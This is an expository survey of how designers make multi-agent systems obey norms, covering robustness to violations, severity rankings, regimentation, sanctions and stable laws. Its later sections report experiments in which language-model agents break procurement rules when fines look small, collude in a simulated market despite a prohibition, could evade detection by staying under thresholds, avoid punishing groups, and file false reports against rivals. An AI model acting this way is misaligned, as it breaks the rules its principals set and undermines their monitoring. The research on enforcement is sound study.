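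Another way to measure robustness is to count unlawful steps instead of disobedient agents. Ågotnes and colleagues describe a logic by French, McCabe-Dansted and Reynolds in which a property holds robustly if it survives any single violation followed by permanent compliance. At the bridge, one unlawful step is enough to make all nine states reachable. If vehicle 2 goes alone from (W,W), lawful steps can then reach the three recoverable states. If both vehicles go, they collide. Limiting vehicle 2 to one violation therefore gives no more protection than letting it break the law at every step.

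### Serious and minor violations

Counting violations treats them all alike. Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, in *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, rank states by how serious the violations in them are. In their example, a patrol boat, a drone and a helicopter guard a restricted area of sea that an unauthorized boat has entered. Five norms apply:

1. The drone must monitor the area.
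2. If the drone does not monitor the area, the helicopter must.
3. One of the three must intercept the unauthorized boat.
4. If none of them intercepts it, one of them must report it to headquarters.
5. The drone must not reveal its location.

Norms 2 and 4 are contrary-to-duty obligations. Neither aircraft can monitor and intercept at the same time, and the drone reveals its location if it intercepts. The designer considers violations of norms 3 and 4 more severe than those of norm 2, and violations of norm 2 more severe than those of norms 1 and 5.

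Gasparini and colleagues call state *s* preferable to state *t* if *s* satisfies some norm *n* that *t* violates, and *n* is more severe than every norm that *s* violates but *t* satisfies. A state has rank 1 if no state is preferable to it. Otherwise, its rank is one more than the highest rank among the states preferable to it. The table shows how severity changes the ranks of four states.

| State | Norms violated | Rank if all norms are equally severe | Rank with severity |
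|---|---|---|---|
| Drone monitors, patrol boat intercepts | none | 1 | 1 |
| Drone monitors, nobody intercepts, someone reports | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Helicopter monitors, drone intercepts | 1 and 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Nobody monitors, intercepts or reports, and the drone reveals its location | all five | 6 | 15 |

If all norms are equally severe, the state in which nobody intercepts ranks better than the one in which the drone intercepts, because it involves one violation instead of two. Accounting for differences in severity reverses the order, because failing to intercept is worse than moving the drone and revealing its location.

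The ranks provide another series of reachable sets. A designer can exclude all states above a chosen rank and use a model checker, a program that tests formulas automatically, to check what the agents can still achieve. Every state that violates norm 2, 3 or 4 has a rank of at least 4. If the designer allows ranks 1 to 3, the drone may therefore leave its post to intercept a boat, provided that the helicopter takes over the monitoring. Gasparini and colleagues similarly suggest asking, for a larger model with several intruders, whether the three guards can intercept four boats without ever leaving the area unmonitored.

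Numerical penalties are an alternative. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), every norm has a weight, and an agent can temporarily suspend a norm for a penalty proportional to that weight. Gasparini and colleagues object to adding up penalties. If a robbery typically carries six months in prison and a murder 25 years, adding them up would make 50 robberies equivalent to one murder. Under their ordering, no number of minor violations can outweigh a more severe one.

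This creates the opposite problem when minor violations are dangerous in combination. Gasparini and colleagues acknowledge that two moderate violations may have severe consequences together, which an ordering of single norms cannot express, so they propose ranking sets of norms instead. Their method also applies one limit to the whole system, but they are exploring a version with different limits for different agents, so that a designer could examine what happens if some agents commit only minor violations while others may commit serious ones.

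## Making violations impossible or unprofitable

Resilience measures how much disobedience a law can withstand, but a designer may also want to reduce disobedience. Vehicle 2 can still take the actions that Law A forbids, so the legally reachable set predicts what will happen only if something makes the vehicles comply. The designer can make forbidden actions physically impossible, penalize them, or choose a law that the agents have reason to obey anyway.

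### Regimentation

Suppose the designer installs a barrier that holds vehicle 2 at W until vehicle 1 is across. Researchers call this regimentation. The barrier removes the forbidden transitions from the physical system, so the full reachable set shrinks from nine states to the same five that are legally reachable under law A. "No collision" now depends on the barrier instead of on compliance. Vehicle 1 needs no barrier because law A restricts it only in (W,B), which is now unreachable.

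Regimentation does not depend on the agents' goals, since even a vehicle whose goal was to crash could not do so. It also removes the need to detect violations. But the barrier must detect when to open. If it wrongly registers that vehicle 1 has crossed, vehicle 2 can drive onto an occupied bridge, so the deleted transition becomes possible again.

The drawback is that agents can no longer make exceptions. If vehicle 1 breaks down at W, vehicle 2 could safely cross by breaking law A, but the barrier keeps it waiting forever. The barrier may even block exceptions written into the law. If the law lets an ambulance go first but the barrier cannot tell an ambulance from any other vehicle, it blocks a lawful crossing.

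Regimentation also prevents agents from breaking a badly chosen rule. In an example from Dell'Anna and colleagues, a rule limits cars to 15 km/h on a 10 km road, but the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. At 15 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so drivers who obey the rule cannot meet the objective. If speed limiters in the cars enforced the rule, no driver could meet the objective until the designer changed the limiters. With a fine, drivers can still break the rule, and the designer can encourage them to do so by cutting the fine from €10,000 to €5. A more natural remedy would be to raise the limit to 20 km/h, which reduces the trip to 30 minutes.

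### Sanctions

A sanction leaves the forbidden transition in place and changes what follows it. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update* (2013), represent both sanctions and regimentation in one model. Each norm has a condition that activates it, a result that the agent must achieve or avoid, a deadline, and a sanction. An agent violates an obligation if the deadline arrives before the required result, and a prohibition if the forbidden result comes before the deadline. For vehicle 2, a norm close to law A would be:

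- Condition: both vehicles are waiting.
- Forbidden result: vehicle 2 is on the bridge.
- Deadline: vehicle 1 is across.
- Sanction: one fine.

Whether a state violates such a norm can depend on how the system reached it. Alechina and colleagues therefore unfold the graph into a tree of all possible runs and attach the sanction to each violating state in the tree. They represent regimentation as a special sanction that removes every run containing it. Runs with only ordinary sanctions remain, and their fines add up.

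At the bridge, this norm leaves all nine states reachable, five without a fine and four only by incurring one. The norm is slightly more lenient than law A because vehicle 2 pays nothing if it enters the bridge just as vehicle 1 leaves.

To reason about fines, Alechina and colleagues add a limit to the operators of CTL. The formula E<sup>≤*Z*</sup>Fφ means that some path leads to φ and incurs no more than the sanctions in *Z*. They express safety as the negation of such a formula, which means that no path reaches the bad state within that limit. At the bridge, "no path without a fine leads to a collision" is true, but "no path with at most one fine leads to a collision" is false. Such a property guarantees that any path to a collision incurs sanctions beyond *Z*, but it does not rule out a collision. A similar extension of ATL describes what a coalition can guarantee while its members stay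 within a given limit.

Limits on sanctions make verification harder. A program can check an ordinary CTL formula in time polynomial in the size of the graph and the formula, but with these limits the problem is PSPACE-complete, even for one agent. The proof uses norms as a form of memory. Each run first sets a list of variables to true or false and later uses those values to evaluate a logical formula. The graph does not record the values, but the norms penalise any run that later uses a different value for a variable. Deciding whether a run can succeed without a sanction therefore means solving a known PSPACE-complete problem. Alechina and colleagues also mention an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the limit on sanctions but polynomial in the number of states and transitions, which would suit a designer who only needs to consider a few fines.

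In this model, every violation automatically brings its sanction. Real monitors miss some, and Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, warn that designers may be unable to enforce in practice a norm that they could enforce in theory. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, include imperfect detection in a simple condition for deterrence:

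*pS* ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the probability that a violation leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected loss if it does, and Δπ is the gain from the violation. If going first is worth €3 to vehicle 2 and a camera catches one violation in ten, the fine must be at least €30. The calculation assumes that the agent cares about the fine, can pay it, and knows roughly how likely it is to be caught. The designer also has to know how much a violation could be worth, because a €30 fine will not stop a driver who would gain €50 by arriving sooner.

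### Laws that agents have reason to obey

Some laws need little or no enforcement because agents do not benefit from breaking them. In *Normative System Games*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) treat the decision to comply as a game. Each agent has a list of goals, written in CTL and ranked from least to most desired. A system's value to an agent is the rank of the most desired goal that the system guarantees.

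In their example, two agents want a resource that only one can hold at a time. The holder can keep it or hand it over. The proposed law forbids either agent from keeping it. The table shows each agent's gain compared with having no law, with agent 1's gain first.

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 does not comply | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

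Without the law, an agent is sure only that it will always have some chance of getting the resource again. If both agents comply, each is certain to get it again and again, which is two places higher on its list. An agent that disobeys while the other complies does better still, because it is certain to get the resource again and can then keep it.

Ågotnes and colleagues call a law individually rational if every agent is better off when all comply than without the law. This law is individually rational but not stable. A stable law, which they call a Nash implementation, is one that no agent can benefit from breaking alone. Here, if agent 2 complies, agent 1 gains 3 by disobeying and only 2 by complying. If agent 2 disobeys, agent 1 gains nothing either way. The numbers only rank outcomes, so we cannot use them to calculate how large a fine would make this law stable.

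Checking whether a given law is stable takes polynomial time. For each agent, the designer compares the value of full compliance with the value when that agent alone disobeys. Finding a stable law is NP-complete, even for two agents.

At the bridge, whether law A is stable depends on vehicle 2's goals. If each vehicle's only goal is that no collision can occur, the law is stable, because vehicle 2 would lose that guarantee by disobeying and vehicle 1 has nothing to gain. But if vehicle 2 cares even more about having a chance to cross first, the law is not stable, because only disobeying gives it that chance. The method needs no monitor or punishment, but the designer has to know the agents' goals and how each agent ranks its own. It also assumes that each agent decides once, before the system starts, whether to obey throughout. An agent that can change its mind might obey only until a violation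 would serve its goals better.

Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, considers cautious agents, who judge each strategy by its worst possible outcome. As in Moses and Tennenholtz's game with a single choice of strategy, the law must leave each agent a strategy that guarantees it a chosen payoff if the other agent obeys. To be stable, the law must meet two further conditions:

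- No forbidden strategy has a better worst case than the permitted ones, as long as the other agent obeys.
- All of an agent's permitted strategies guarantee it the same payoff.

A convention is a law that prescribes exactly one strategy for each agent. A law that leaves agents some choice can be stable even where no convention is. Tennenholtz gives the example of two investors with four options, A, B, C and D. Both do reasonably well if they keep to A and B. If a convention tells investor 1 to choose A, investor 2 can profit by choosing D, and if it tells investor 1 to choose B, investor 2 can profit by choosing C. But D does badly against B, and C does badly against A. If the law only forbids C and D, investor 2 does not know whether investor 1 will choose A or B, so the risk of a bad result deters it from choosing C or D. Investor 1 faces a similar risk.

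This deterrent works without a monitor, but it depends on the agents being cautious. An investor who cared about average returns and expected the other investor to choose A almost every time might well risk choosing D. Some games have no stable law, whatever payoff the designer aims for. Finding a stable law when one exists is NP-complete in general, although it takes polynomial time if one agent's number of strategies is at most about the logarithm of the other's.

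In *Enforceable Social Laws*, Boella and van der Torre (2005) extend Tennenholtz's problem by adding a control system that enforces the law. The designer then has to choose both a law and a control system, and choosing the control system raises its own computational problems. They study control systems based on sanctions and consider monitors that cannot observe everything. In the resource example, a designer could keep the law against holding on to the resource and look for a control system that makes disobedience unattractive.

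### How often language models obey a rule

Recent experiments measure how well agents that run on large language models comply with rules. These agents receive their rules as written text and can usually break them.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The instructions included an environmental regulation requiring certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so following the rule cost at least $2,400 more. The uncertified suppliers also delivered faster. Okamoto and colleagues varied the wording of the rule and the description of its enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times per model.

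When the rule was a plain command and the instructions mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. The other two did so in 96% and 83% of trials. When Okamoto and colleagues added to the instructions that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models, most sharply in Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

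The deterrence condition explains part of this pattern. Okamoto and colleagues put the chance of a fine at roughly 20% in the first case and 80% in the second, although the models saw only words such as "unlikely". The expected fine is then $480 in the first case, well below the cost of obeying, and $5,760 in the second, well above it. But the condition does not explain why the models obeyed when there was no fine. A weak sanction can therefore be worse than a bare prohibition. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

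Average compliance across all wordings and fines ranged from 43.5% for the least compliant model to 89.5% for the most compliant. These averages understate compliance with a clear rule, because under one of the three wordings the models were told only that a regulation existed, and under another they were told that it was not mandatory.

With the vaguest wording and the small fine, an urgent deadline from the user reduced compliance to 9% or less in every model. When Okamoto and colleagues added an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked, one model recovered to 100%, but three remained at 0%. The experiment covers a single scenario, and with 25 trials per combination the smaller differences could be due to chance.

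Each model in this experiment acted alone, but Okamoto and colleagues did test the effect of news about others. Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% after it learned that another company had been fined. The presence of other agents may also matter. *Emergence World* (2026) describes an agent based on Claude Sonnet that committed no violations in 1,826 actions in a simulated world populated only by Claude agents, but broke rules in retaliation in a world shared with other models. One agent is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a compliance rate measured in one population will hold in another.

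### Prohibition and enforcement in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written rule with active enforcement in a market run by language models. The market was a form of Cournot competition: two firms made the same two products and chose how much of each to produce every round, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could collude without communicating by specialising in different products, which reduced competition and kept prices high.

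The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions prohibited them from colluding, dividing the market or restricting output. In the third, a program enforced a public "governance graph". Its nodes were the legal standings a firm could have: active, warned, fined or suspended, with routes back to good standing. The program checked the published quantities for signs of collusion and moved firms through the graph according to fixed rules. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could not produce anything for several rounds, so the scheme combined sanctions with temporary regimentation.

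Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three matched and three mixed pairs. They graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the levels expected from independent, profit-maximising firms.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
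| Mean collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written prohibition made little difference on average, and in two of the six pairs the mean grade was higher with it than without. The governance graph lowered the grade in all six pairs but did not produce full compliance. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. Even with enforcement, a designer who assumed that the firms would stay within the rules would have been wrong in most runs.

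The result has other limits. The program detected collusion partly from specialisation and concentration, the same measures that determined the grades, so a firm that learned to stay just below the thresholds would have looked compliant. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Firms under the governance graph also received a notice every round with their current standing and advice to diversify, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the notices from that of the fines. The market had only two firms, which could not talk to each other.

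The prohibition also competed with the firms' main instruction, which was to maximise long-run profit. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether a written rule can outweigh an opposing goal, but its results are a poor guide to agents whose goals do not conflict with the rule.

Enforcement also works only if agents cannot avoid it. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which language-model agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that did not. Agents based on GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while models trained for step-by-step reasoning chose the other group and exploited it.

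When no central program can watch every agent, the agents may have to report each other. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tests this in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. In the simplest version, the system removed an agent as soon as another agent reported it. Badly behaved agents filed false reports against competitors, and in the marketing and chatbot simulations the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as badly behaved ones. The system worked better when it tracked how reliable each agent's reports had been and penalised repeated false reports increasingly heavily.
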